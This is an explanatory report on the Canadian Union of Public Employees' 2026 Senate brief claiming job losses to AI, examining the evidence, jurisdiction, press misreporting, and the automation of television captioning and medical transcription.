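# CUPE's 2026 submission to the Canadian Senate on job losses from artificial intelligence

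## CUPE, the Senate study and the basic terms

In March 2026 the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) told a committee of the Canadian Senate that some of its members were already losing their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI). The union named closed captioners for television stations, medical transcriptionists, hospital dispatchers and food-service workers in long-term care. It made the claim in one sentence of a written brief, CUPE's *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026), which is mostly about the laws and public programs the union wants.

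### The union

CUPE has more than 800,000 members, which makes it the largest union in the country. Despite its name, some of them work for private companies. CUPE's web page *Sectors of work* divides the membership into eleven sectors. Health care is the largest, with over 225,000 members, followed by municipal services (about 170,000) and elementary and secondary schools (160,000). Universities and colleges have just over 73,000 members, and energy has over 45,000.

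Three of the four occupations are in health care. The captioners presumably belong to the communications sector, which has about 6,100 members, less than 1% of the union. More than 98% of the sector's members are in Quebec. Captioning jobs could all disappear with little effect on CUPE's total membership and even less on national employment figures. CUPE gave senators no headcount for any of the four occupations.

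CUPE has more than 2,363 locals (the branches that represent members at particular workplaces) and 3,946 collective agreements, the contracts that set pay and conditions. More than 70% of those agreements are with locals of 100 members or fewer. A member's protection against new technology therefore depends partly on the wording of an agreement that may cover only a few dozen people. The national office presumably learns of a change at one hospital or station from the local there, so it would be likely to notice job losses but would have trouble counting them. CUPE also has a stake in the matter because it bargains for these workers and is asking for legislation on their behalf.

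### What a Senate committee can and cannot do

The Senate is the appointed upper house of Canada's Parliament. Its committees examine bills and carry out special studies, which are investigations of topics not tied to a bill. According to the Senate of Canada's *Fundamentals of Senate Committees* (2025), most committees can begin a special study only after the Senate adopts an order of reference, which sets the subject and normally the deadline.

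The Senate adopted the order for the AI study on 2 October 2025, on a motion by Senator Rosemary Moodie, who chairs the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology (the Social Affairs Committee). The Senate of Canada's *Order of Reference* (2025) authorizes the committee to study the impact of AI in Canada, with particular attention to data governance and sovereignty, to ethics, privacy and safety, and to "the risks, benefits and social impact". The order does not name employment, but employment fits easily under social impact, and the list is open-ended. The final report is due by 31 December 2026, and only a vote of the Senate can change that date.

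Within this mandate the committee can hear witnesses, collect documents and publish its conclusions. It can also summon people and order them to produce records, so in principle it could demand staffing figures from a hospital. Committees rarely compel anyone, because most witnesses come voluntarily.

The committee can make recommendations, but it cannot change the law or order an employer to keep, retrain or compensate anyone. If the full Senate adopts a committee's report, the recommendations become the Senate's own but are still not binding. The government does not have to reply unless the Senate adopts the report and requests a response. The government's leader or representative in the Senate then has 150 calendar days to table a response or explain why there is none. A committee can also table its report on a special study for information only, in which case no vote is required.

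The Senate of Canada's Social Affairs Committee tabled an interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026), on 18 June 2026. It covers an exploratory first phase of six meetings between February and May, in which the committee heard 29 witnesses and received 28 written submissions. The senators named the labour market as one of the subjects for later phases.

### Briefs and testimony

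Senate committees receive evidence in person and through written briefs, which anyone may send. The Senate of Canada's *How to Participate in a Senate Committee Study* (2021) recommends keeping a brief to about ten pages, giving specific examples and supporting opinions with facts. Once a brief is available in both English and French, the committee's clerk distributes it to the members and it becomes part of the public record. The guide doesn't describe any step for verifying a brief's contents.

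Witnesses testify by invitation. They make a short opening statement and take questions from senators, and the Senate publishes a transcript. They rarely take an oath, unlike witnesses in court, and parliamentary privilege protects them from legal action over what they say in the meeting, but they have to answer the questions. If a CUPE official testified, senators could ask how many captioners had lost work, at which stations, and what software had replaced them. The brief contains only what the union chose to include.

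CUPE gave the Social Affairs Committee only written evidence. It is not among the 29 witnesses listed, and neither is any other trade union, hospital or long-term-care operator. Senators therefore had no chance in the first phase to question the union or health-care employers about the jobs in the brief. The list of submissions in the Senate's interim report marks CUPE "organization only", but that label alone does not show whether a group testified. It also appears beside Evidence for Democracy, whose interim executive director testified on 6 May.

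CUPE also spoke to senators for a separate AI study, and the two appearances are easy to confuse. The Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights (the Human Rights Committee) is studying AI's effects on human rights and economic security, especially for vulnerable groups. That study began with a motion recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Committee Authorized to Study the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights* (2026). Sarah Ryan, CUPE's acting director of research, presented to the committee in person. CUPE's online summary of her presentation groups her warnings under jobs and training, electronic monitoring, algorithmic management (software that assigns, evaluates or disciplines workers) and bias. The summary does not mention the four occupations.

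### Job loss, layoff, attrition and attribution

CUPE's brief uses the term "job loss", which is broader than "layoff". For example, a hospital with ten typists who transcribe doctors' recorded notes might buy dictation software and, over the next three years, not replace four typists who retire. The hospital would then have four fewer jobs without having laid anyone off.

The hospital in this example has four fewer jobs, although no typist lost the job she held. A job loss is a job that ends, whether or not somebody was in it at the time. A layoff is the more visible kind, in which the employer lets a current worker go because it no longer has work for that person. The hospital used attrition, which means cutting jobs by not replacing people who leave.

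Layoffs tend to produce notices, grievances and claims for unemployment benefits. Attrition may show up only as a smaller payroll, and much of the harm falls on people who would have applied for the vacant jobs and whom no records count as displaced. The distinction also matters for remedies, since a law requiring employers to retrain workers who lose their jobs would cover nobody in the typists' example.

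Attribution, which means showing that AI caused the loss rather than budget cuts, contracting out or falling demand, is harder. The four jobs ended after the hospital bought the software, but the hospital might also have had its budget cut, sent some typing to an outside company, or found that its doctors had begun typing their own notes. The test is whether it would have replaced the retiring typists if it had never bought the software. Good evidence would be a management memo linking the vacancies to the purchase, or a comparison with a similar hospital that kept the old system and went on hiring. Sometimes the causes cannot be separated. If the outside company won the contract because its own software let it charge less, AI and contracting out both explain the loss.

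Defining AI is also difficult. In its interim report, the Senate of Canada treats it as a broad group of technologies, from programs that forecast outcomes from past data to programs that generate text, images or audio. A scheduling program that follows rules a person wrote in advance would fall outside many definitions, but it could eliminate the same job. Anyone asking whether AI caused a job loss therefore needs to know what the employer installed.

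### Tasks and occupations

An occupation consists of several tasks, and software usually takes over only some of them at first. A hospital typist types dictated reports, but also checks drug names, fixes the layout and phones doctors about inaudible passages. Dictation software automates the typing. Whether it eliminates the typist's job depends on how much other work is left and what the hospital decides to do with the time saved.

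As a hypothetical example, if the ten typists spend 60% of their hours typing and the software halves that time, the hospital saves 30% of their hours, the equivalent of three full-time jobs. It could cut three posts, clear a backlog of reports, or move the typists to other work. The occupation survives in every case, but with three fewer people if the hospital cuts the posts.

CUPE made a similar distinction in its submission. The union expects AI to automate certain tasks, which can lead to restructuring. It links job loss to cases where AI can perform the functions of an entire job classification, a category of work with its own duties and usually its own pay rate. The arithmetic above suggests that this distinction is a little too simple, because an employer can cut positions well before software can do the whole job. Jobs may therefore have been lost even in an occupation that still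 exists, though showing that software now performs one of its main tasks is not enough to prove that they were.

### Which government makes the rules

Most Canadian workplaces fall under provincial labour law, which limits what a federal committee can usefully recommend. The Constitution does not expressly assign employment to either level of government. David Doorey, who teaches work law at York University, traces the present rule to a 1925 decision, *Toronto Electric Commissioners v. Snider*, in *Supreme Court Reviews Division of Powers in Labour & Employment Law* (2012). The decision gave labour law to the provinces by default, as part of their power over "property and civil rights". Doorey describes three exceptions: industries that the Constitution places under federal authority, people who work for the federal government, and employees whose work is integral to a federally regulated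 business.

The Government of Canada's *List of federally regulated industries and workplaces* includes banks, airlines, telecommunications, and radio and television broadcasting. The Canada Labour Code is the main statute for these industries. The Labour Program, the federal office that administers the Code, counted about 1.0 million employees in the federally regulated private sector in 2024, or 5.8% of the Canadian workforce.

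Hospitals and long-term-care homes are ordinarily provincial workplaces, so provincial law governs the transcriptionists, the dispatchers and the food-service workers. Of the four occupations, only television captioning is likely to fall under federal law. A captioner employed by a broadcaster comes under the Canada Labour Code, but one who works for an outside captioning firm might not.

In the case Doorey discusses, Tessier, a Quebec company that rented out heavy equipment, argued that it fell under federal law because it earned about 14% of its revenue from loading and unloading ships. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in 2012, because the shipping work was a small part of the business and the employees who did it were not a separate unit. By the same reasoning, a firm that captions some television and many university lectures could well fall under provincial law. CUPE referred to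 workers who did captioning "for TV stations", which doesn't specify who employed them, although nearly all of the union's communications members work for federally regulated companies.

The sectors where CUPE reported AI use but not job loss are also split between federal and provincial jurisdiction. Universities and colleges are generally provincial. In the energy sector, atomic energy and pipelines that cross provincial or international borders are federal, but much of the rest is not.

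Ottawa can still help provincially regulated workers through spending, such as on employment insurance or training programs, but it has much less power to regulate their employers. When the government consulted on changes to the Canada Labour Code in April and May 2026, it asked how to improve training for workers affected by AI and automation. The Labour Program's *Consultation Document* noted that the measures would not affect provincially regulated workplaces, so a hospital transcriptionist, for example, would not benefit from them.

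## What the brief says about job losses and how it was reported

CUPE makes its claim about lost jobs in one sentence on page 5 of the brief. At least one news outlet combined that sentence with a weaker claim on page 4, and so reported layoffs in industries where CUPE had mentioned only the use of AI.

### The two sentences

CUPE wrote on page 4, in a general section on AI at work, that its members "are reporting AI use in many sectors" and gave health care, energy, universities and colleges as examples. The surrounding figures, some from Statistics Canada, measure how many organizations have adopted AI. A power company that bought software to forecast demand would count as using AI even if it later hired more people.

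On page 5, in a section on job loss and training, CUPE wrote that it was "already seeing job loss" in "certain sectors and job classifications", and gave the four occupations as examples.

The sentence doesn't contain the word AI, but the two before it are about automation by AI, so CUPE clearly meant readers to take AI as the cause. It didn't explain how it had established that. It also introduced the occupations with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete. Energy workers are not on it, so CUPE made no claim about them either way.

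CUPE didn't say how many jobs were lost, when, in which province or at which employer. It also didn't identify the software or say whether the jobs ended through layoffs or attrition. It cited no source, and none of the brief's 15 endnotes is in the section on job loss.

CUPE's sentence on job losses gives no numbers, so it would be true whether each of the four occupations had lost a handful of jobs or several hundred. Lack of space is a weak excuse for the omission, since CUPE included figures elsewhere for the average amount Canadian employers spend on training ($240 per employee a year) and the power demand of an AI data centre (more than 100 megawatts).

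### How the press reported it

The Western Standard, a news site based in Alberta, covered the brief secondhand, citing Blacklock's Reporter, an Ottawa subscription news service. It said CUPE members were reporting layoffs tied to AI in industries including health care, energy and post-secondary education. The brief supports the claim of job loss in only one of those three, health care, and never uses the word "layoff".

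The article's quotations help explain the mistake. The Western Standard printed the page 4 sentence and then the page 5 sentence, with only "the union wrote" between them, and cut the second one off just before the list of occupations. A reader would naturally take "certain sectors" to mean the energy companies and universities in the previous line. The article does list the four occupations correctly earlier, and an attentive reader might notice that none of them has an obvious connection to energy or universities. The article does not quote Blacklock's wording, so the error could have started with either outlet.

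The mistake made the claim look much bigger, because CUPE has about 118,000 members in energy and post-secondary education combined, far more than in communications. The mistake also leads anyone checking the claim to look in the wrong sectors. A reporter who asked power companies for layoff notices and found none might conclude that CUPE had invented the losses, when the union had not claimed any at those companies.

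### The October 2025 submission

CUPE had made this claim earlier, in its *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* (2025), a response to the federal government's public consultation on a new national AI strategy five months before the brief. In a list of the risks that AI poses to workers, CUPE wrote that it was already seeing job losses in communications, post-secondary education and health care.

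This earlier version is less detailed. CUPE named three sectors but no occupations, and again gave no figures or source, although the document has 41 footnotes. Near the beginning, the union acknowledged that Canada did not yet have a complete picture of AI's effect on job loss. It also referred to its own research and consultations with members, which the claim was probably based on.

The Western Standard was wrong about what CUPE had told the Senate, but the error looks a little less serious because CUPE had claimed job losses in post-secondary education in a different document, from October. CUPE did not claim job losses in energy in either document.

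CUPE has not explained why it moved universities and colleges from the job-loss list in October to the AI-use list in March. The union may have had doubts about the evidence, or it may have picked only its clearest examples for the Senate. The March version is more useful because an investigator can check for lost hospital transcription jobs much more easily than for unspecified losses across a whole sector.

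Before that, CUPE had described job loss as a possibility. Its brief on Bill C-27, a privacy and AI bill that never became law, listed "widespread job loss" among the possible results of leaving AI unregulated. By October 2025, the union was saying it was seeing job losses.

### What Sarah Ryan told senators

Ryan gave the most informative version of the claim in testimony on 13 April 2026 (Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights, *Evidence*, 2026). Ryan's opening statement put job loss first among four risks to workers, but supported it with estimates of what AI might do. One estimate, from the International Labour Organization, was that 16% of jobs in women-dominated occupations are at high risk of automation, compared with 3% in male-dominated ones. Jobs already lost came up only under questioning, which may be why CUPE's online summary of the presentation leaves them out.

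Rosalie Wyonch of the C.D. Howe Institute, a think tank, testified next and told senators that 89.4% of Canadian firms that had used AI reported no related change in employment. Senator Kristopher Wells of Alberta said the two witnesses' statistics were very different and asked both where theirs came from.

Ryan replied that they were partly saying the same thing, because private companies had not adopted AI on a wide scale. Ryan thought the public sector might be further along in places, particularly in hospitals, but said there was "a lack of data right now". CUPE knew from its own members, Ryan said, that a lot of medical transcription jobs in hospitals and captioning jobs at television stations had been eliminated. Ryan didn't mention hospital dispatch or long-term-care food services.

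"A lot" is stronger than anything in the brief, but it isn't a number. Ryan also said the captioners were "at TV stations", where the brief has "for TV stations". If Ryan meant this literally, the broadcasters employed these workers directly and federal labour law would have covered them, but the answer was unscripted, so its exact wording is probably weak evidence.

Ryan then added a qualification that is not in the brief. Some of CUPE's collective agreements protect workers against job loss, so "the individual worker does not lose their job" even though technology now does the work. For example, if a hospital stopped using transcriptionists and moved one of them to the admissions desk at the same pay, the transcription job would be gone by Ryan's account, but the worker would still be employed.

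CUPE's examples include some jobs that ended without a layoff, so the Western Standard's wording was inaccurate even for health care. Figures on layoffs or unemployment claims would not count those jobs either. CUPE's use of the term "job loss" adds to the difficulty, because the brief uses it for software taking over a whole job classification, while Ryan used it for a worker being let go.

Wells called the situation "sort of the Wild West" and said the federal government might need to develop baseline data, especially on the most immediately threatened occupations. No senator asked Ryan how many transcriptionists or captioners had lost their positions, where they had worked, or how many had kept a job with the same employer. The committee chair next asked Ryan about legal challenges to decisions made by algorithms.

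The table compares the four accounts by sector.

| Account | Communications | Health care | Universities and colleges | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPE, October 2025 | Job losses | Job losses | Job losses | No job-loss claim |
| CUPE, March 2026 | Job loss in TV captioning | Job loss in transcription, hospital dispatch and long-term-care food services | AI use only | AI use only |
| Ryan to the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights, April 2026 | Many captioning jobs eliminated | Many transcription jobs eliminated | No job-loss claim | No job-loss claim |
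| Western Standard on the March brief | Lost jobs in TV captioning | "Layoffs", plus the three occupations | "Layoffs" | "Layoffs" |

### What CUPE is in a position to know

A union has good sources on whether jobs have disappeared. Employers commonly have to notify it of layoffs, its stewards handle the grievances that follow, and its locals can see from seniority lists and dues records how many people work in each classification. A local could tell from these records, without a national survey, that it had 12 transcriptionists in 2022 and has three now. CUPE also encourages members to watch for new systems, and *Understanding artificial intelligence*, its guide for members, describes tools the union is developing to help them spot new technology at work.

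CUPE is less able to tell why the jobs were lost. The union complains in its brief that employers regularly bring in AI without telling workers or their unions. If that is right, CUPE will have missed some losses that AI caused. It may also have blamed AI for losses that had other causes, because a local that sees only an unfilled vacancy has to guess at the reason. The monitoring also seems to be fairly new. In October 2026, public-sector unions in Ontario were still telling their local bargaining units to find out how AI was being used in their workplaces, according to Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* (2026).

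CUPE also stands to gain from the claim in lobbying and bargaining. That same month, Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) named CUPE as one of two unions bringing language about AI into contract talks.

Most of the brief does not depend on its sentence about job losses. CUPE asked for limits on electronic monitoring, a ban on basing major employment decisions on the output of algorithms, stronger privacy laws, and bias audits before an employer uses such a system and every year afterwards. It also wanted data centres to run on clean energy. Its demands for retraining and income support depend most on the job-loss claim.

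Ryan's testimony was also fairly restrained. Ryan told senators to take technology executives' forecasts about the end of white-collar jobs "with a grain of salt" because they were partly a sales tactic, and volunteered that some members had remained employed. A witness trying to alarm the committee would probably have left out both points. This makes it more likely that CUPE was passing on what its locals had reported, although it doesn't show that the locals were right about what caused the job losses.

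Telecommunications unions have gone further in putting a figure on job losses. The Canadian Telecommunications Workers' Alliance, which includes CUPE, Unifor and the United Steelworkers, appeared before a House of Commons committee on 30 April 2026. Narcity's *Telecom union wants restrictions over use of AI* reported that Roch Leblanc of Unifor put the losses at roughly 20,000 jobs. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion* lists similar losses by employer, with 11,000 Canadian jobs lost at Telus and about 8,000 at Bell since 2023.

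The cause of the cuts is disputed. The companies attribute them to efficiency and to changes in how they serve customers, while the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, sides with the unions in blaming technology. The employers also have a reason to avoid blaming technology, since their collective agreements contain language meant to prevent layoffs caused by technological change. Moving work abroad makes the cause harder to identify. Leblanc told the committee that at least one company was using AI to mask the accents of offshore agents, which would mean the software was helping people in another country do the work.

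Still, an outsider can check the Telus and Bell figures against company records and then debate the cause. CUPE has not published anything comparable for its four occupations. In a news item dated 7 October, CUPE (2026) described its demands at the first meeting of a federal advisory council on AI and labour. It called for better employment insurance for workers who lose their jobs but did not say how many of its members had lost theirs.

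## Speech recognition and television captioners

CUPE's *Sector profile* for communications reports that around 50 people lost captioning jobs because of AI in 2024 at two employers, the Quebec television network TVA and the post-production company SETTE. CUPE's brief does not include this figure. TVA has described the same change in a report to its regulator. Whether software caused the losses depends on what captioners did and how much of it software can now do.

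### The job before automation

Closed captions show a broadcast's dialogue as text, along with speaker names and sounds such as laughter, for viewers who are deaf or hard of hearing. A captioner working on a recorded show can stop to look up a name, but one working on live television can't pause. People on live television sometimes speak at more than 200 words a minute, much faster than most people can type on an ordinary keyboard.

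*Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) describes the two captioning methods that most broadcasters preferred until recently. A stenocaptioner types on a shorthand machine whose key combinations stand for syllables, words and phrases, and a computer converts them into ordinary spelling. A respeaker listens through a headset and repeats the dialogue to speech recognition software. Respeakers talk steadily, say the punctuation aloud and shorten the dialogue when it gets too fast. The software has to recognize only one voice, often one it has already adapted to.

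TVA's captioners apparently repeated the words into speech recognition software, at least on live shows. Groupe TVA's *Rapport sur l’amélioration de la qualité de sous-titrage* (2022), submitted to the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the federal broadcasting regulator, describes training some employees in voice recognition and buying new headsets and microphones for captioning. Staff also maintained an in-house dictionary, prepared some captions before broadcast and corrected mistakes afterwards. TVA was therefore already using speech recognition before it automated captioning, and automation removed the need for someone to repeat the words.

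### How automatic captioning works

An automatic captioning system takes sound directly from the broadcast, divides it into slices lasting a few hundredths of a second, and measures which frequencies are strong in each. A neural network trained on many hours of transcribed speech then estimates which letters or word fragments best fit the measurements.

Many words sound alike, so the system also uses the neighbouring words to choose between them. It can still choose wrongly, as when the letter "I" came out as "eye" in one of Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen's test clips. More context would help, but on live television the system can't wait long for the rest of the sentence.

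The software then adds commas and question marks based on pauses and wording, and labels changes of speaker based on differences between voices. It breaks the text into short lines and sends them to equipment that adds them to the broadcast signal. The whole process typically takes two or three seconds, compared with an average of four to seven for human captioners in Britain and the United States.

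A person can correct the text before it goes out, but on a live show this adds delay, and fully automatic systems omit the step. People still have to add new names and terms to the software's dictionary. TVO (2025), Ontario's public educational broadcaster, reported that it sends scripts and running orders to its captioners in advance. People also have to score samples for accuracy and correct the captions before a live show airs again. None of these tasks requires listening to every minute of live television, which was the core of a respeaker's job.

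### Two ways to measure accuracy

Word error rate is the older and simpler measure:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

The NER score, which Pablo Romero-Fresco helped develop, also takes account of how much each mistake matters:

(N − E − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total deduction for editing errors, such as leaving out a detail, and R is the total deduction for recognition errors, meaning wrong or garbled words. The Canadian scoring guidelines are in an appendix to the CRTC's *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards relating to the accuracy rate* (2019). An evaluator deducts nothing for a harmless difference, 0.25 for a missing detail or a mistake the reader can mentally correct, 0.5 for nonsense or a missing main point, and 1 for a false statement that the reader would believe.

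Suppose a newsreader speaks 200 words and the captions contain these seven errors:

| Spoken | Caption | Word error | NER deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis | Deniss | Substitution | 0.25 |
| its | it's | Substitution | 0.25 |
| patients | patience | Substitution | 0.25 |
| The water is not safe | The water is now safe | Substitution | 1 |
| um | (missing) | Deletion | 0 |
| yesterday | (missing) | Deletion | 0.25 |
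| the | the the | Insertion | 0.25 |

The four substitutions, two deletions and one insertion give a word error rate of 7 ÷ 200, or 3.5%. The NER score is based on the 199 words in the captions, which omit two words and add one. E is 0.25 for the missing "yesterday", and R is 2 for the wrong or extra words. The score is (199 − 0.25 − 2) ÷ 199 × 100, or about 98.9.

The CRTC's minimum NER score for live English captions is 98, so these captions pass, although anyone relying on them would think unsafe water was safe. Word error rate counts that mistake the same as the misspelling of Dennis. The NER score counts it four times as heavily, but averages it with all the correct words. The misspelling "Deniss" is harmless, but if the software substitutes another real person's name, the caption may accuse the wrong man of a crime.

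The Canadian guidelines also treat all subjects as equally important, so captions lose no more points for a false evacuation route than for a false hockey score. Evaluators score ten minutes of a show at a time. At 150 words a minute that is about 1,500 words, and a score of 98 allows 30 points of deductions. In principle, a newscast's captions could pass with 30 false statements. Real captions are much more accurate than that, but captions that pass can still contain a dangerous mistake.

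### The CRTC's rules

Live English captions have needed an NER score of at least 98 since March 2020. They may lag behind the sound by no more than six seconds on average. Broadcasters must have certified evaluators score two live shows a month and must report the results every year. Captions for recorded shows must aim for 100% accuracy, including spelling. The minimum for live French captions is 85%, but this is not an NER score and is not directly comparable with the English figure.

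The English rule replaced a word-for-word test that required at least 95% accuracy. Broadcasters told the CRTC in 2014 that none of them could consistently meet that standard, and only 19% of the 265 shows in one monitoring project met it. The *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024) describes how broadcasters and caption users' groups then agreed to evaluate the NER model as an alternative.

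Nothing in these standards requires a human captioner. In 2019 a group of independent local stations told the CRTC that voice recognition saved money but might have difficulty reaching 98 in the short term. They asked for a temporary minimum of 97, and the CRTC refused. The accuracy requirement was probably the main regulatory obstacle to automating live English captions, but it becomes less of one as the software improves.

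The most recent decision, the CRTC's *Regulatory policy for closed captioning provided by online streaming undertakings* (2026), was published on 25 May. It requires larger streaming services to caption all their new original shows within a year, 80% of their catalogues within four years and everything within five. Captions for new original recorded shows must be 100% accurate. The policy sets no accuracy rate for live ones because the CRTC thought it had too little evidence to choose one. The CRTC also published draft orders to put the policy into effect, and later extended the deadline for replies to comments on them to 24 July.

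The policy neither bans automatic captions nor requires anyone to check them. The CRTC chose a five-year timetable partly because a faster one could overwhelm human captioners and would probably lead services to rely heavily on AI. It also expects better software to make captioning large catalogues more feasible. The new rules will create a lot of captioning work, but it's hard to say how much people will do.

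### How good automatic captions are

In *Fit for What Purpose?*, Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen gave an automatic captioning system called Lexi a certification test designed for human captioners. Its English captions averaged 98.56, a clear pass. In an earlier study of British, American and Canadian captions, human averages ranged from 98.9 to 99.4.

Lexi did well on talks and interviews but scored only 95.3 on a podcast in which four people talked quickly and over one another. Excluding speaker-label errors raised the podcast's score to 97.4, still a fail, and the overall average to 99.03. Punctuation caused 65% of the other errors, most of them minor. Less than 1% were false statements that a viewer would believe, compared with about 5% in earlier studies of live captions. The captions also omitted the word "pornography" from the end of a sentence, apparently because of a filter for offensive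 language.

TVO reported better scores for its broadcasts after its captioning supplier switched from respeaking to automatic recognition, with an average of 99.35 for the year to November 2025. However, a broadcaster can choose which of its shows to score, and one captioning company warned the CRTC in 2019 that this could inflate the results. Neither TVO's scores nor the Lexi test, which covered English and Spanish, measures how well automatic captions work in French, the language that matters most for the jobs at TVA.

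Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers are less satisfied than one might expect from the scores. Individuals and accessibility groups told the CRTC that automatic captions were worse when nobody oversaw them. One group wanted a target of 100% even for live shows. Deaf viewers often cannot tell when a plausible caption is wrong, because they cannot compare it with the sound as hearing viewers can. Unlike fully automatic systems, human live captioners normally correct serious mistakes as they go.

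Most of the deaf people and groups that took part also wanted streaming services to caption everything, and some argued that advances in technology had made this possible. The participants object mainly to unsupervised software, and would presumably prefer an automatic caption to none.

### The cuts at TVA and SETTE

In its *Rapport sur l’amélioration de la qualité de sous-titrage*, filed in November 2024, Groupe TVA called manual captioning "archaïque" and, above all, too expensive. It said it had needed to replace its old system with fully automated ones that use AI. TVA considered the quality already good, though it gave no accuracy scores and acknowledged that live shows with overlapping speakers and background noise remained difficult.

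TVA's account of its system is much better evidence of cause than a union's impression that software was to blame, but it does not mention captioners' jobs. The company still had staff checking the captions' accuracy and updating the dictionary.

TVA's financial losses were clearly part of the cause too. Its network had an operating loss of $65 million in 2023, and the company announced 547 job cuts that November, on top of 140 in February. TVA's licence requires it to caption its shows, so it could not save money by ending captioning and instead chose software as a cheaper way to produce the captions.

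Without the software, TVA might have hired an outside captioning company, and some of its captioners might have lost their jobs anyway. Vox Pictura, in a brief asking the Quebec government for rules on caption quality and AI, complained that some broadcasters make producers use captioning firms whose prices are low enough to endanger quality. But TVA used AI, so it seems fair to call AI a direct cause of any captioning job losses there.

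The figure of 50 job losses is less certain because it comes only from CUPE. The union didn't divide the 50 between TVA and SETTE or say whether all were laid off, although "lost their jobs" suggests that most were. The split matters because federal notice rules depend partly on how many workers a change affects at one employer. TVA's report doesn't help establish what happened at SETTE. CUPE calls the workers "subtitling members", and some of those at SETTE, a post-production company, may have worked on translated subtitles instead of closed captions.

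The totals for TVA's larger cuts, 547 posts and later another 87, do not measure jobs lost to AI. The 547 posts covered the whole company and may include some of the 50 captioners, so adding those two figures could count people twice. TVA Group (2025) announced the 87 cuts in November 2025 and blamed the long decline in advertising revenue.

Other broadcasters have adopted automatic captions with less obvious effects on employment. CBC/Radio-Canada, the national public broadcaster, reported in 2025 that it had introduced AI captioning on cbc.ca to cover more of its online video. Some of that video might otherwise have had no captions, in which case the software replaced nobody. At TVO, an outside supplier did the respeaking, so any job losses would have been there. Such suppliers are automating quickly. AI-Media, the international company behind Lexi, relied mostly on respeakers until 2023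 and now produces an estimated 80% of its live captions automatically. A count of layoffs at television stations would miss any respeakers who lost work at such suppliers.

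## Dictation software, AI scribes and medical transcriptionists

The Ottawa Hospital began replacing its medical transcriptionists with dictation software in about 2012, more than a decade before TVA automated its captions. About 50 CUPE members received layoff notices. The best-documented recent case is in Newfoundland and Labrador, where a change in 2026 affected about 80 transcription jobs, but a different union represents those workers. AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the note, have spread quickly since 2025. They are most common in primary care, where they mainly replace typing that doctors did themselves.

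### Who types and who checks

Traditionally, a doctor records a spoken report after seeing a patient, and a transcriptionist listens to the recording, types the report and corrects mistakes.

Speech recognition software can produce a first draft from the same recording. The transcriptionist then listens and corrects the draft instead of typing from scratch. Alberta Health Services says its transcriptionists do both kinds of work. Typing speed matters less when software writes the draft, but the transcriptionist still has to know medical vocabulary well enough to notice a wrong word.

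The separate job of transcriptionist disappears when the doctor works directly with the software. A doctor can dictate into the patient's electronic record, correct the words as they appear and sign the report, so there is no recording to send to a transcriptionist. With an AI scribe, the doctor doesn't dictate. The software turns the conversation with the patient into a structured note, which the doctor reviews and signs.

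Someone still has to check the text the software produces. CUPE warned in *Ottawa Hospital introduces system that raises concerns* that editing would fall to doctors' secretaries, who were already overloaded. In *First wave of layoffs for medical transcriptionists set to take place*, it expected doctors to do the editing, though it thought some might hire help and others might not edit at all.

### From hours saved to jobs lost

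Consider a hypothetical hospital that produces 1,000 reports a month, each of which takes 20 minutes to type, for a total of about 333 hours. If software writes the drafts and a transcriptionist needs six minutes to correct each one, the total falls to 100 hours. If a full-time employee works 150 hours a month, the hospital needs about 0.7 full-time transcriptionists instead of 2.2.

If the doctors dictate straight into the record, the transcription hours fall to zero. But if they spend two extra minutes checking each report, that adds 33 hours of doctors' time, which costs the hospital far more per hour than transcriptionists' time.

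The number of jobs lost still depends on whether the hospital has a backlog to clear, replaces transcriptionists who retire, or sends recordings to a contractor. It also depends on how many reports the hospital produces, since it would need about 3,300 a month to keep its transcriptionists as busy as before.

A change in how doctors keep records can also reduce the work. Fletcher Allen Health Care, a hospital in Vermont, installed electronic records that doctors could type into directly, and a few months later, in the fall of 2009, it introduced software that drafted reports for transcriptionists to edit. According to HealthExec's *Vermont provider to cut 30 transcriptionist jobs due to health IT*, the new records alone had cut transcription volume by 27% by the time the hospital announced that 23 employees would lose their positions. In the example above, a 27% drop would reduce the 100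 hours of correction to 73, even with no improvement in speech recognition.

### Job cuts at Canadian employers

CUPE's undated statements about The Ottawa Hospital are probably from 2012, because one cites a study from October 2011 and says the first layoffs were due on 10 and 11 September. About half of the 50 transcriptionists were in that first group. Most had more than ten years of seniority, and many worked offsite, some as far away as Montreal. The collective agreement gave them a chance of reassignment within the hospital, but those with the least seniority could end up without work.

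There is little doubt about the cause, because the hospital replaced the transcriptionists with dictation software, Dragon Medical. Its maker, Nuance, listed lower transcription costs among the hospital's aims, along with safer and better-coordinated care. Nuance reported savings of $7 million on transcription and documents available two weeks sooner.

Nuance also reported that the hospital created 37,000 documents a month with the software, compared with 3,000 before. These figures are hard to accept as a comparison of how much was typed, because 3,000 documents divided among 50 transcriptionists is only 60 each, or about three per working day. The earlier figure probably excludes much of what they typed, and the later one may include short notes that doctors used to write by hand.

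It is less clear how many of the 50 ended up unemployed. In a later round of cuts, The Ottawa Hospital eliminated 290 full-time-equivalent positions in the 2013–14 fiscal year, and six employees left involuntarily. The rest moved to other jobs in the hospital or took early retirement or voluntary exit packages. If the transcriptionists fared similarly, most of the 50 who received notices did not become unemployed.

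In British Columbia, the threat to transcriptionists was outsourcing. On 22 March, apparently also in 2012, health authorities in the Lower Mainland, the region around Vancouver, asked companies to bid for the work of more than 130 transcriptionists. The request put those jobs at risk, but it doesn't show that any were lost. According to *Plan to contract out medical transcription threatens patient confidentiality*, the Hospital Employees' Union, CUPE's health division in the province, objected that outsourcing would endanger the accuracy and confidentiality of patient records.

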